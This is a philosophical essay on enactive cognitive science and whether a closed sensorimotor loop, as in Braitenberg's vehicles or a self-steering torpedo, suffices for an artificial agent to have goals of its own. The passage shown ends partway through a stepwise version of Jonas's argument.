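# Enactive cognitive science and whether a closed sensorimotor loop is enough for intentional agency in artificial agents

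## Intentionality, agency and the sensorimotor loop

Enactive cognitive science treats perceiving and thinking as activities of a living body in its surroundings, while most of cognitive science has treated them as the processing of internal descriptions of the world. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch launched the approach in 1991 with *The Embodied Mind*, which argues that a creature has to act on the world and sense the results before anything in that world can mean something to it. Engineers have long known how to build machines that act and sense in this way, which raises the question of whether such a machine has goals of its own, as an animal seems to, or only behaves as if it did.

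In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described a simple machine that we can use to examine this question. It is a small cart with two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each driven by its own motor. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and the motor turns faster when the sensor receives more light. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left. The left sensor receives more light because it is closer, so the right wheel turns faster and the cart swings towards the lamp, speeding up until it hits the lamp. If the builder uncrosses the wires, the same cart turns away from the light. Smart's *Planet Braitenberg* (2020) shows the trajectories of both versions. Braitenberg called the first vehicle aggressive and the second a coward, but he reminded readers that the vehicles contain only what their builders put there.

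It is unclear whether the vehicle with the crossed wires wants the light. It reaches the lamp from many starting points and corrects its course after a nudge, which is much of the evidence people use when they say a moth or a dog wants something. But the vehicle's two wires are enough to explain everything it does.

### Intentionality and goals of one's own

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to stand for them, as a belief is about rain or a search is for food. Intending to do something is only one of the states with this property, alongside believing, hoping and fearing. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, noticed that the object of such a state need not exist. For example, an animal can search for water in a dry valley. The simplest vehicle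 has nothing comparable. When someone switches the lamp off, the sensors read zero, the motors stop, and no part of the machine remains directed at the missing lamp. This is not a decisive test, because a vehicle with a memory circuit could go on circling.

The same entry equates having intentionality with having mental representations, or contents, which many enactivists cannot accept. *Introduction* (Ward, Silverman and Villalobos, 2017), a survey of the varieties of enactivism, describes Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's view that simple creatures are directed at things in their environment without representing them as being any particular way. The looser definition of intentionality, as being about *or* directed at something, allows for this view.

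Intentional agency requires more than being about something. It means acting for goals that are the system's own, in a world that matters to it. A photograph of a dog is about a dog, but it does nothing and nothing is at stake for it. The difficulty is in saying what makes a goal the system's own, and here philosophers distinguish two kinds of teleology, or goal-directedness. A system has intrinsic teleology if its goals arise from its own organization, and extrinsic teleology if someone outside sets the goals or reads them into its behavior. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) give the thermostat as a clear example of extrinsic teleology. It holds a room at a temperature, but its "agenda" belongs to whoever designed it and set the dial. Their point is that an observer can correctly describe a system's behavior as goal-directed even if the system doesn't have those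 goals itself.

### The loop as a pair of equations

The vehicle and the thermostat share a structure, the closed sensorimotor loop. What the system does changes its surroundings, or its position in them; that changes what its sensors register; and what the sensors register changes what it does next. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modeled agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems (a dynamical system being a set of possible states plus a rule for how one state leads to the next) which are jointly responsible for the agent's behavior. In discrete time steps the idea takes two lines. With the letters changed, they follow the scheme in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025):

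e′ = E(e, m(a))

a′ = A(a, s(e′))

Here *a* is the state of the agent and *e* is the state of the environment, including the location of the agent's body. The function *m* turns the agent's state into a movement, *s* turns the environment's state into a sensor reading, and the prime marks the state one step later. The first line shows how the agent's movement affects the environment, and the second shows how the sensor reading affects the agent.

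For the vehicle, *a* is a pair of numbers, the drive on the left and right motors, and *e* is the vehicle's position and heading relative to the lamp. Suppose the lamp is off to the left and the sensors read 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right. The wires cross, so the left motor has a drive of 0.4 and the right motor 0.6. In the first line, *m* converts these drives into wheel speeds, and *E* moves the vehicle forward while rotating it to the left. The lamp is now closer and nearer the center line. In the second line, *s* gives new readings of, say, 0.65 and 0.55. Both are higher because the lamp is closer, and they differ by less because it is more nearly straight ahead. *A* sends these readings across the wires, giving motor drives of 0.55 and 0.65. The loop then repeats, with the vehicle moving faster and turning less sharply.

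The rate of turning is proportional to the left reading minus the right one. It is zero when the lamp is straight ahead, and any drift to one side produces a difference that turns the vehicle back. This feedback fully explains the vehicle's reliability. The vehicle is also an unusually simple case, because *A* does not depend on its first argument, the previous internal state, as it does in most agents. The motor drives depend only on the current reading.

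*A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) distinguishes how sensor readings vary when an experimenter imposes the movements, which opens the loop, from how they vary when the agent's own internal activity produces them. Suppose a vehicle steers itself towards a lamp. An experimenter who pushes it around the room and records the readings learns a good deal about the lamp and the sensors, but sees the vehicle approach the lamp only after letting go, because the approach is a property of the whole loop.

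The equations contain no agency, according to *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015), which uses a similar scheme and remarks that it describes an arbitrary coupled dynamical system. Two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam satisfy it, and either clock could be treated as the agent. The equations also do not fix the boundary between agent and environment. The version above counts the wheels and chassis as part of the environment, while Buhrmann and colleagues give the body its own variable and say that the choice is conventional for their purposes. The choice hardly matters for building models, but it matters a good deal for whether a goal is the system's own, because such a goal needs an owner, and a boundary that depends on the modeler's convenience does not identify one.

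A goal can be included in the mathematics, but only as an addition to the dynamics. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a "good set" *G*, a subset of the joint states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if *G* contains some non-empty set of states that the coupled system never leaves once it is inside. If *G* is the set of states in which the vehicle is pressed against the lamp, the vehicle qualifies, since its motors keep it there. The same vehicle with the same wiring also qualifies as a regulator of motor speed if *G* is the set of states in which both motors run above a certain speed. Nothing in the dynamics makes the lamp the real goal. Virgo and colleagues say explicitly that the observer imposes the good set. They say this of organisms too, although their definition covers an animal keeping its own body temperature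 steady as well as a thermostat controlling a room. On their account, then, regulating its own internal state is not enough to make a goal the system's own.

### The problem of meaning

Froese and Ziemke ask how anyone could design an artificial system so that relevant features of the world appear significant to the system itself, and not only to its designer or observer. This problem of meaning predates the robots to which they apply it. It grew out of symbolic AI, the dominant approach in the field's first decades, in which a program stores sentence-like descriptions of the world and applies formal rules to them. Symbolic AI succeeded in well-defined domains but did badly at moving a body through a room, and critics came to think the problem was more fundamental than a shortage of rules or computing power.

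John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified the frame problem in 1969 as a technical difficulty in logic. A program that reasons about moving a block needs a rule saying that the block's position changes. It also needs rules saying that the block's color, the door's position and almost everything else stay the same, and writing them all down is hopeless. Philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, broadened this into the problem of how a system can pick out the few facts relevant to what it is doing without first going through all the others. Adding facts about which facts are relevant seems only to postpone the problem. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of symbolic AI, argued that such additions are just more meaningless facts.

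The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990, is the problem of how a program's symbols could mean anything to the program itself. A program may link the symbol for "horse" to the symbols for "animal" and "hoof", but those link only to further symbols. Similarly, a person who knows no Chinese could look up one Chinese word after another in a Chinese dictionary and never learn what any of them meant. The program's users know what a horse is, but the program has only the symbols' shapes and the rules for manipulating them. Harnad thought that connecting symbols to the world through a robot's senses was a crucial part of the solution, but the philosopher John Searle had already rejected that remedy.

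Embodied AI, which Rodney Brooks and others developed from the late 1980s, went further than Harnad by doing without stored descriptions. As Ward and colleagues recount, Brooks's robot Herbert wandered around laboratories at MIT collecting empty drink cans without maintaining a central model of the building. Braitenberg's vehicle avoids both classical problems in the same way. It has no list of facts to search for relevance and no symbols to ground, because the lamp acts on its motors directly. Froese and Ziemke nevertheless think that the light does not matter to a machine of this type, because its goals come from outside. If they are right, embodied AI avoided two problems that arise from the problem of meaning without solving the problem of meaning itself.

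### Enactive cognitive science and its two strands

*The Embodied Mind* appeared while Brooks was building these robots, and it used his work as an example of its approach. Ward and colleagues quote the book's short definition, in which perception "consists in perceptually guided action" and cognitive structures emerge from the recurring sensorimotor patterns that make such guidance possible. Varela, Thompson and Rosch drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty's philosophy of bodily experience, Buddhist practice and theoretical biology, and they opposed the idea that the mind's job is to mirror a world that is already there. On their view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* entry summarizes it, an organism "brings forth" a domain of significance through its activity. Froese and Ziemke note that many researchers would now hesitate to call Brooks's robots fully enactive. The reason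 is that the book's ideas have developed in two directions, which offer the vehicle different prospects of counting as an intentional agent.

Sensorimotor enactivism treats perceiving as a skill. Its main proponents, J. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, set out to explain how someone can see a whole tomato while only its front faces the eye. They argue that perceivers have a practical grasp of how the view would change if they stepped to the side or turned the fruit. They call these regular dependencies of sensation on movement sensorimotor contingencies. Their explanation does not depend on the perceiver being alive, and O'Regan holds that a machine without biological life could perceive and even be conscious, provided it also had cognitive access to what it perceives and some sense of self. By that standard, the vehicle is too simple. Its sensor readings depend on its movements in regular ways,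 but it has no grasp of these contingencies, though a more capable robot might.

The other strand, usually called autopoietic enactivism, starts from the organization of living things. Autopoiesis is the self-production by which a cell makes the parts that keep it going. Some members of this strand dislike the label, and the word "autopoiesis" does not occur in *The Embodied Mind*, which speaks of autonomy. The standard illustration is a bacterium in a sugar solution. Sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism that needs it, so the bacterium's metabolism gives the sugar a value that chemistry alone does not. The vehicle, by contrast, does nothing to keep itself in existence, and its wires and wheels will last about as long in the dark as in the light. On this view a better controller would not help, because the light would still be neither good nor bad for the vehicle.

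These positions conflict less than they might seem to, because sensorimotor enactivists mostly want to explain perceptual experience and say little about where goals come from. Froese and Ziemke argue that if perceiving is the exercise of a skill, there has to be an agent that exercises it, so the sensorimotor account still needs a notion of agency. Goncalves, in a 2025 dissertation, also judges the autopoietic strand the more robust of the two, but classes it as a biologically grounded form of functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. If that classification is right, the appeal to life need not rule out artificial agents, but it would require them to have the right kind of organization.

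### Three questions and a fourth

Much of the disagreement about robots and agency comes from confusing two questions. The first is whether a closed sensorimotor loop is necessary for agency, that is, whether anything could have goals and a meaningful world without acting and sensing the results. The second is whether the loop is sufficient. If it is, the vehicle and probably the thermostat are agents too. Froese and Ziemke, following Ezequiel Di Paolo, hold that the loop is necessary but not sufficient. The failures of programs without bodies may suggest that a loop is needed, but they do not show that having one is enough. A robot's success at its task also does not show that the task is the robot's own.

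A third question is whether a model of an agent is itself an agent. Suppose the vehicle exists only in a computer, where one program calculates both lines of the equations and the lamp is a pair of coordinates. The program could reproduce the path of a physical vehicle exactly without settling the question. The question is more pressing for a model of a cell that lives by taking in sugar, since the computer takes in none. Dreyfus had objected that an AI for which things were significant in the way they are for us would need a model of a body very much like ours, which no one could build. Froese and Ziemke reply that a model's purpose is to help explain a phenomenon, not to replicate it. Their reply defends simulation as a method, but it also implies that we can learn what agency requires from a simulation that is not itself an agent.

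Whether an agent is conscious is a further question. Froese and Ziemke sometimes move between saying that a robot does not care what it is doing and saying, with Thomas Nagel, that there is nothing it is like to be one. These are different claims, since someone could grant that a bacterium has goals of its own and still doubt that it feels anything. Enactivists disagree about how much of consciousness their theories explain. O'Regan offers his as an account of consciousness in general, while Noë limits his to the character of perceptual experience and leaves some of the preconditions of consciousness to the autopoietic strand.

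## The case that a sensorimotor loop is necessary, and that it is enough

The argument that a machine like Braitenberg's vehicle has a purpose is about forty years older than the vehicle. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and it became one of the starting points of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

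### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified an object's behavior by what an observer can see from outside, ignoring its internal structure. Behavior is active when the object supplies the energy, so a thrown stone's behavior is passive. Active behavior is purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else.

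They admitted that this definition was vague, and they tied it to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring the water to the mouth, not which muscles contract in which order. They also denied that all machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. They did call a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful".

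The torpedo owes this status to negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the next movement. Suppose the torpedo points 40 degrees away from a stationary target and at each step turns back by a fraction *k* of its error θ. The next error is then

θ′ = (1 − k)θ

With *k* at 0.5, the error falls from 40 degrees to 20, 10 and 5. With *k* at 2.5, the torpedo overcorrects, and the error swings from 40 to −60 to 90. Rosenblueth and his colleagues described such growing oscillations in a machine that chases a moving light, and compared them to the movements of a patient with cerebellar damage lifting a glass of water. The patient's hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The idea that organisms and machines share a mechanism has in its favor that it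 led to this specific hypothesis about the brain.

The account also answers an old objection to purposes in science, that a purpose would have to be a future event causing a present one. Signals from the target's current position steer the torpedo. The same scheme covers more elaborate purposes by adding prediction to the feedback. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that the same analysis of behavior applies to machines and organisms, and that no characteristic unique to either group had appeared "so far".

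The 1943 paper uses the word "intrinsically" to distinguish a torpedo, which corrects its own course, from a gun, whose performance includes no goal. The word does not mark whether a goal arises from a system's own organization or was given to it by someone else. The torpedo steers itself towards a ship that only a navy wants to sink. Negative feedback explains how a physical system can reach a goal reliably, but not whose goal it is. The philosopher Hans Jonas later made a similar complaint against cybernetics.

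### Robots, networks and grounding

Rodney Brooks also used the loop to replace internal descriptions of the world in his robots. He built their controllers in layers, each running from sensors to motors. In one early robot, the lowest layer prevented collisions, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. None of them used a map. To locate a wall, the robot sensed it again, and Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. Froese and Ziemke note that many researchers then used simulated evolution to choose the connections between sensors and motors, so that no engineer had to decide which features of the surroundings were relevant.

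In *Neuroethology, Computational*, a review of research that models the nervous systems of whole simulated animals, Cliff (1995) argues against studying neural networks outside a sensorimotor loop. Cliff's example is a network that learns to tell photographs of faces apart. The experimenter decides in advance how to turn a photograph into numbers and what each output stands for, and the network succeeds if someone can interpret its outputs as correct. To explain an animal with such networks, a researcher has to assume that they could eventually be linked in a chain from the senses to the muscles. But a real nervous system may not divide into such modules, and its signals may not match the formats the experimenter chose. Cliff therefore recommends modeling the whole pathway from sensing to movement, in an environment where actions affect later sensations.

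He did this himself with a simulated male hoverfly that chases other flies to find a mate. The program calculates the fly's visual input, the networks pick out a target and turn the fly, and the turn changes the next visual input.

Cliff's point is about method, but it suggests a stronger one about meaning. If someone swaps the labels on two outputs of the face network, so that the output for Alice now stands for Bob, nothing in the network changes and only its user is misled. If someone instead swaps the connections that turn the hoverfly left and right, the fly veers away from its target and loses it. A signal in the fly's loop has consequences for the fly even if nobody interprets it, whereas the meaning of the face network's outputs depends on the people who read them. This is probably the best reason to think a loop is necessary for meaning, but it is a weaker reason to think a loop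 is enough. Cliff treats Braitenberg's talk of fear and love as an observer's description of simple mechanisms. He also notes that researchers judge an artificial agent's behavior by criteria such as computational or economic efficiency, whereas the test for an animal is whether it survives to reproduce.

Rolf Pfeifer, another leading figure in embodied AI, drew a bolder conclusion. Pfeifer gives a formula for what internal symbols have to achieve in the classical picture:

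decode[encode(T)(encode(X))] = T(X)

*X* is a situation in the world and *T* is a change to it. If *X* is a block on a table and *T* moves the block to a shelf, the program has to turn both into symbols, compute with them, and produce symbols that decode to a block on a shelf. The symbol grounding problem concerns this encoding and decoding, which people usually do for the program. A robot that pushes the block and senses where it went does not need people to do this. In a passage that Froese and Ziemke quote, Pfeifer wrote that for such an agent the problem is "really not an issue", because "anything the agent does will be grounded in its sensory-motor coordination".

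This is convincing if grounding means a reliable connection between an agent's internal states and its surroundings. It does not follow that the agent has goals of its own, and Pfeifer's other views suggest that he did not expect it to. His principles for designing robots include one on "value", which covers the agent's motivations and the feedback it receives about its actions, so he treated motivation as something to design in addition to coordination. He also insisted that behavior belongs to the agent and its environment together. In Herbert Simon's example, an ant's winding path across a beach reflects the shape of the sand as well as the ant. If that is right, a path leading to a goal does not show that the goal is the ant's.

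### Sensorimotor contingencies and machines

O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor contingency theory, published in 2001, requires more of an agent than Pfeifer did, because the agent must exercise mastery of the relevant contingencies to perceive something consciously. For example, visual stimulation stays the same as the eyes move along a straight line but changes when they move off it. Seeing the line as straight means being attuned to this pattern, even if the perceiver could not describe it. The theory explains the difference between seeing and hearing in the same way, since turning the head changes what reaches the eyes and the ears according to different rules.

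Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, compare this mastery to riding a bicycle, which consists in keeping one's balance, avoiding obstacles and taking curves. They think internal representations do nothing to explain that skill. They accept that a guided missile can "sense" an aircraft, because it responds appropriately when the aircraft moves, but they do not think it perceives the aircraft, because a perceiver can use its sensing in a broad range of situations and express it in many kinds of behavior. To be fully conscious, a perceiver must also be able to use what it senses in planning and thought and, if it is a typical adult human, in speech. Degenaar and O'Regan therefore hold that sensorimotor capacity of the right sort and degree is enough, without metabolism or self-production, but that not just any closed loop provides it.

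One objection is that perception needs a perceiver, and that a perceiver must be autonomous in a way that only living things are. Degenaar and O'Regan reply that there is more than one notion of autonomy. A strong notion requires that a system had a part in making its own organization. A weaker one requires only that its behavior shows systematic patterns that the present environment does not determine. On the weaker notion, a system's aims can be its own even if evolution or a designer fixed them completely.

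They also use Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a living man. This "swampman" has no past and played no part in making himself, yet they think his experiences would be as vivid as anyone's. They also consider an organism that can no longer develop new perceptual abilities because of a drug. As long as it still responds to its surroundings, they see no good reason to deny that it has experiences.

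They treat feeling similarly, though more tentatively. A thirsty person who sees a glass of water is already inclined to pick it up and drink. If such inclinations are part of what it is for the glass to matter to that person, then the way it matters may belong to perception itself, and we may not need to appeal to metabolism to explain it. They concede that this goes well beyond the core of the theory.

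To show where sensorimotor and autopoietic enactivism disagree, Degenaar and O'Regan imagine two systems. The first is alive but can do only what a guided missile does, and it gets nutrients only when it guides the missile successfully. The second walks, talks, responds to people's moods, distinguishes its conscious from its unconscious responses and writes papers about the mystery of its own experience, but it runs on batteries and eventually wears out. Autopoietic enactivists have to say that only the first could be conscious, while sensorimotor enactivists have to say that only the second could. Degenaar and O'Regan don't claim to have proved the sensorimotor answer, but they favor it because people learn to use the concept of conscious perception from what others say and do, without knowing anything about their metabolism.

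Degenaar and O'Regan's argument is strongest as a warning against assuming that perception requires life just because all known perceivers are alive. It bears less on intentional agency, because their weaker notion of autonomy covers a system whose designer fixed all its aims. Critics of the loop deny that such aims are the system's own, and calling them its own does not settle the dispute. Degenaar and O'Regan leave open whether some forms of autonomy require self-production, because their topic is what perceptual consciousness consists in.

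### Bacteria that swim towards food

Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken proposed in 2006 that sensorimotor coordination is already a minimal form of cognition, and their main example was the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The cell swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a new, more or less random direction. It is too small to compare the amount of food at its two ends usefully, so it compares the amount now with the amount a few seconds ago. If the concentration *c* is rising, that is, if

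c(now) − c(a few seconds ago) > 0

the cell tumbles less often and keeps swimming the same way for longer. No single run has to point at the food for the bacterium to drift towards it. Unlike the simplest vehicle, the bacterium has an internal state that carries a trace of the recent past, and this makes the same concentration good news at one moment and bad news at another.

A bacterium that switches on its enzymes for digesting lactose is responding to its surroundings, but it changes only its own chemistry. When it swims, it changes its location and so what it encounters next. Van Duijn and his colleagues think cognition begins with this kind of movement, and that the step from metabolism to movement matters more than the later step from bacteria to brains.

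Chemotaxis, as biologists call this kind of swimming, is the most persuasive example of the loop because the loop is simple and the goal seems to be the bacterium's own. But it is poor evidence that the loop alone is enough, because the bacterium also has a metabolism that needs the food. Van Duijn and his colleagues include this in their proposal by requiring the coordination to belong to a self-producing body. The later discussion of what models can show about agency covers simulations that combine a sensorimotor loop with a metabolism.

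### Viability constraints and the robot on the table

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart separated cognition from self-production altogether in 2004. By their definition, which Bourgine (2010) repeats, a system is cognitive if and only if what it senses triggers its actions "in a specific way, so as to satisfy a viability constraint". A viability constraint is a set of permitted states that the system has to stay inside. They support the definition with two examples, which Froese and Ziemke describe.

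The first example is a hypothetical robot that must keep moving on a table without falling off. It has a sensor at the front that points downwards. The robot drives forwards until the sensor no longer detects the table, then backs up and turns. Detecting the missing tabletop is a sensation, turning is an action, and the sensation triggers the action in a way that keeps the robot moving and on the table. The robot is therefore cognitive, though it does not produce any of its own parts.

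The second example is a mathematical model of a simple chemical system. Its membrane keeps decaying, and the reaction it encloses supplies new parts that fill the holes. As long as repair keeps up with decay, the membrane and the reaction maintain each other, so the system is autopoietic. But Bourgine and Stewart found nothing in it that counts as a sensation or an action. They concluded that autopoiesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. On their view, a living system is one that is both autopoietic and cognitive.

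Froese and Ziemke object that nothing limits what may count as a viability constraint. An experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. The robot would then be cognitive while it stayed on that half and stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, even though crossing makes no difference to the robot.

Part of this objection fails. The definition requires the robot's sensations to trigger its actions *so as to* satisfy the constraint, and a robot that cannot detect the middle of the table satisfies the new rule only by luck, so it was never cognitive with respect to that rule, whichever side of the line it was on. But the experimenter can restore the objection by painting a stripe across the middle and adding a sensor that makes the robot turn back when it reaches the stripe. The robot then meets the arbitrary rule reliably and because of what it senses,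 but the rule still matters only to the experimenter.

A defender could accept this and say that nothing is cognitive in itself, only with respect to some constraint. That makes the definition consistent, but we can then no longer use the constraint to identify the robot's own goal. Virgo and colleagues' observer-imposed "good set" had the same problem.

Another possibility is to restrict which constraints count. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (Barandiaran, 2003) ties them to a system's essential variables, the quantities it must keep within limits to survive, such as an animal's temperature or blood sugar. This excludes the painted stripe. It would also allow a robot's battery charge to count if running out of power is a kind of death for a robot. Enactivists deny that it is, since a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot.

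Beer and colleagues (2024) show how to derive a constraint from a system's organization without choosing it in advance. Their system is a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that rebuilds itself one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Beer and colleagues describe it as a closed network of processes that regenerate one another, and extract its "intrinsic viability constraint" from a graph of its interactions. This constraint would not include an experimenter's rule that gliders must stay in the left half of the grid, because the same processes run in the same way everywhere.

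This restriction removes the arbitrariness, but it also makes the table robot much weaker evidence for the loop. The table's edge could still count as a real constraint, since a fall might smash the robot, but the robot can stand still indefinitely without harm. More importantly, the glider's constraint exists because the glider continually rebuilds itself. A defender who requires all viability constraints to come from such self-maintenance has accepted much of what the enactivists wanted to add.

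Bourgine and Stewart also probably did not intend the robot to show that something can literally be cognitive without producing itself. They left "viability constraint" vague on purpose, so that the definition could cover non-living systems by "metaphorical extension". If the robot is cognitive only metaphorically, it does not support the literal claim.

Froese and Ziemke's second objection concerns Bourgine and Stewart's definition of an action as an interaction that affects the nearby environment or changes the system's relation to it. By that definition, the robot acts when someone shoves it across the table. A defender might exclude the shove by borrowing the cybernetic requirement that the system supply the energy. But this would also exclude a soaring bird, which Rosenblueth and colleagues list as an example of passive behavior because the air supplies the energy. A bird that tilts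 its wings to stay in a rising current is plainly doing something. Froese and Ziemke follow Di Paolo in requiring instead that the system regulate its exchange with the environment, which the bird does.

### Whether a loop is necessary

The torpedo and the table robot are relevant to whether a loop is enough. Whether a loop is necessary depends on what "having a loop" means. An agent might need to be in a loop now, to have been in one in the past, or to be able to enter one.

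In the cybernetic paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues rule out the first reading for individual movements. They call a frog's strike at a fly purposeful even though it ends too quickly for signals from the frog's eyes to correct it. They require only that signals from the goal direct the behavior "at some time".

Paralysis is a stronger example. Patients with locked-in syndrome can often move only their eyes or eyelids, yet Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eye, so a very narrow loop can serve a very wide range of goals. The case of the anesthetist Scott Smith is stronger still, because for a time he could not move at all. In 1947 he had colleagues paralyze him completely with a form of curare while a machine kept him breathing. He stayed conscious throughout and afterwards gave an accurate account of what had happened around him, so he could still perceive and think, and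 presumably he still wanted things.

Sensorimotor theorists can answer that Smith kept his mastery of how movement changes sensation, as a cyclist with tied hands still knows how to ride. Noë says that Smith had to acquire this mastery by moving, because someone can test and learn the relevant patterns only through self-movement. This is plausible as a claim about how human beings learn, though hard to test, because even severe paralysis from birth usually spares some movement, often of the eyes. If it is meant as a claim about what perception is, it conflicts with the swampman example, since the swampman never learned anything. Degenaar and O'Regan therefore treat a history of interaction as part of the explanation of how perceivers come to have their abilities, but deny that experience consists in having such a history. The swampman is far-fetched, and philosophers who think that meaning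 depends on history reject their verdict on it, so the example does not refute the historical reading, though it does show that the reading needs a separate argument.

Dreaming raises a similar difficulty. During REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, the brain blocks most muscles except those used for breathing and moving the eyes, and little of what reaches the senses affects the dream. Yet a dreamer can seem to see a house and try to escape from it. The house does not exist, so the dream also has the feature of intentionality that interested Brentano. Noë responds that dreams tend to be unstable and poor in detail because the dreamer has no real world to check them against. That may explain how dreaming differs from seeing, but an unstable dream of a house is still about a house. The more promising reply is that dreams draw on abilities the dreamer uses when awake, but accepting it again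 means giving up the claim that a loop must be operating during the dream.

Systems whose only actions are words also test the claim. Suppose a program exchanges messages with a person. In the equations for the loop, the person is part of the environment, *m* produces a message and *s* takes in the reply. What the program writes affects what it receives, so it has a closed loop in the formal sense. If it changes its arguments until the person agrees to something, it also shows negative feedback. The same program has no loop if it prints one answer and receives nothing back, so whether it meets the requirement depends on how people use it.

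Excluding such programs therefore requires a more specific condition than a loop, such as a body that moves through space. Sensorimotor contingency theory gives a reason to require a body for perception. A person's replies don't depend on the program's messages in anything like the way light from a tomato depends on eye movements, so conversation alone could not give the program an experience of red. It is less clear why wanting something, or trying to bring it about, should require eyes or limbs, and the assessment of today's language models depends partly on this question.

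The necessity claim handles the frog, Smith and the dreamer best if it requires only that an agent be able to enter a loop, but "able" needs a stricter sense. In a loose sense, almost any program is able to enter a loop, because someone could connect it to a robot. Smith was able to in a much stronger sense, because his brain was already organized to guide movement and only the drug prevented it. The necessity claim is most defensible when it uses this stronger sense, so that an agent must already be organized in a way that would let it act and respond to the results if nothing blocked it. The hoverfly argument supports this claim, because the role of the fly's signals depends on how they would affect its flight, even when it is not turning. Acting for a goal is part of the definition of agency, so it is unsurprising that agency requires some connection with action.

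## Why a loop is said not to give an agent its own goals

Much of the enactivist case against the sufficiency of the sensorimotor loop goes back to a critique of cybernetics that the philosopher Hans Jonas published in 1952 and included in his 1966 book *The Phenomenon of Life*. According to Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, Jonas accepted cybernetics as a theory of signals and feedback in machines, but objected when Wiener and his allies used the same concepts to explain animal behavior and even thought. If they were right, a single theory would cover matter and mind, which Jonas believed no theory had done since Aristotle's. He thought that cybernetics left out need, and that without need there is no purpose.

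### The torpedo without a pilot

Jonas adapted the cyberneticists' example of a target-seeking torpedo by first imagining a pilot inside it, who watches the target and works the rudder. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is an instrument. Then a regulator replaces the pilot, receiving signals from the sensors and sending commands to the rudder, and the torpedo takes the same course. Jonas says the regulator does not have the purpose, since it is one more mechanical part. He also finds it odd to suppose that the purpose passed to the torpedo as a whole when the pilot was replaced. The purpose remains with the people who launched the torpedo.

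A cyberneticist could object to this last step that the torpedo as a whole did change, because it can now steer itself. Jonas's answer depends on what he means by a whole. In a passage that Froese and Ziemke quote, he asks whether the mechanism has an identity that makes it "the bearer of purpose, the subject of action, and the maker of decisions". He thinks a sensor and a motor that someone has coupled together lack such an identity, so purposive action also requires a center of "concern" between sensing and moving.

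Jonas used the phrase to describe how the entire organism exists, not an extra component between the sensors and the rudder. A feedback mechanism can be running or at rest, and "in either state the machine exists". An organism has to keep going, because "to be going is its very existence". A torpedo in storage is still a torpedo, but a cell falls apart if its chemistry stops for good. Jonas concludes that an organism is concerned at least with continuing to exist. Froese and Ziemke call the machine's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing".

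Jonas calls the organism's condition needful freedom. The organism is free of any particular matter because it constantly replaces its molecules while remaining the same organism, and it is needful because it dies if the supply of new matter stops. A mechanic can replace a robot's parts one by one, but the robot does not do this for itself, and nothing happens to it if the replacements stop.

For Jonas, a thing has concerns only if it can cease to exist and its own activity holds off that end. A torpedo can blow up and a vase can break, but neither has any concerns. The vase, for example, does nothing to keep itself intact.

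### Why the light means nothing to the vehicle

In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks what could make engaging with the world meaningful for a robot. The paper revises his 2003 argument, which applies Jonas's criticism to the robots of embodied AI. Braitenberg's vehicle illustrates the difficulty. Someone who uncrosses its wires may be pleased or annoyed that it now avoids the lamp, but nothing is at stake for the vehicle.

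We can compare this with *E. coli*. Suppose a mutation reverses the bacterium's response to sugar, so that it tumbles more often when the concentration rises. It drifts away from its food, its metabolism slows, and if it finds nothing else to live on, it dies. The reversal is bad for the bacterium whatever any observer thinks of it.

The important difference between the vehicle and an animal is what happens after rewiring, not how easy the rewiring is. A skilled enough surgeon might rewire a dog's brain so that the dog ran away from its bowl, and this would not show that the dog had never wanted the food. But the dog would then go hungry, which does not happen to the vehicle. The vehicle with crossed wires may smash itself against the lamp, but that puts it in the same position as the vase. Di Paolo, quoted by Froese and Ziemke, describes the world of such a robot as "quite devoid of significance".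 Saying that the robot cares about what it is doing is only a figure of speech.

### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets out the reasoning as a list of premises, but it can take this form:

1. A system is an intentional agent only if it acts for goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if reaching or missing it matters to the system itself.
3. Something can matter to a system only if the system keeps itself in existence by its own activity, and would cease to exist if that activity stopped.
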